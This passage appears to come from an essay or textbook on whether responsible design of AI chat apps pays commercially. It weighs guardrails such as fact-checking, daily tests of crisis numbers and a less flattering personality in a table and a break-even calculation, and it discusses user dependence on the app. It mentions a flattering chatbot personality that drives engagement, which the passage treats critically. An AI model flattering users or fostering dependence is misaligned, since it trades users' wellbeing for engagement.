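Responsible design is most likely to pay when customers can see it, when the company has to pay for the harm it causes, or when a business customer insists on it. It can also pay when the company gives up little for it. Moonshot, for example, removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and still released a model that was better at hacking than its predecessor.

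The chat app's guardrails differ a good deal in these respects:

| Guardrail | Who would notice it | Likely effect on the business |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts such as opening hours | Most users, often | Pays, because people abandon an app that keeps getting things wrong |
| Testing the crisis numbers every day | Almost nobody | Costs so little that preventing one lawsuit would pay for years of it |
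| Passing on the date of the last crisis response | Nobody, until a family sues | Depends on how often families sue and win |
| A personality that flatters less | Every user, and some will like it less | Probably loses some engagement at first; the effect after a year is unknown |

The company can work out the break-even point for the guardrail that uses the date of the last crisis response. The guardrail costs about $25,000 for each poisoning it prevents. If one poisoning in 80 led to a $2 million settlement, the average poisoning would cost the company $25,000 and the guardrail would break even. If only one in 200 did, the average cost would be $10,000, and the guardrail would lose the company $240,000 a year. A university contract that required the guardrail and brought in $240,000 a year in profit would offset that loss.

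The guardrail prevents the same 16 poisonings in every version of this calculation. The versions differ only in how much of the cost of the harm falls on the company. This makes dependence the hardest case for the view that safety always pays. A user who slowly withdraws from her friends keeps paying her subscription, may not blame the app and would struggle to prove that it was at fault. A company that reduces her dependence therefore gives up revenue and avoids very little liability.

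Laws and public disclosure can change whether responsible design pays. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. An independent rating of crisis responses, displayed in app stores, might similarly help consumers see how apps differ. A single company can do less to change its own incentives, but it can decide in advance which guardrails to keep regardless of profit. For the chat app, those should include every guardrail against a grave harm. The company can then use the business case to decide smaller questions, such as whether to spend the next $100,000 on more accurate opening hours or a better-looking crisis banner.
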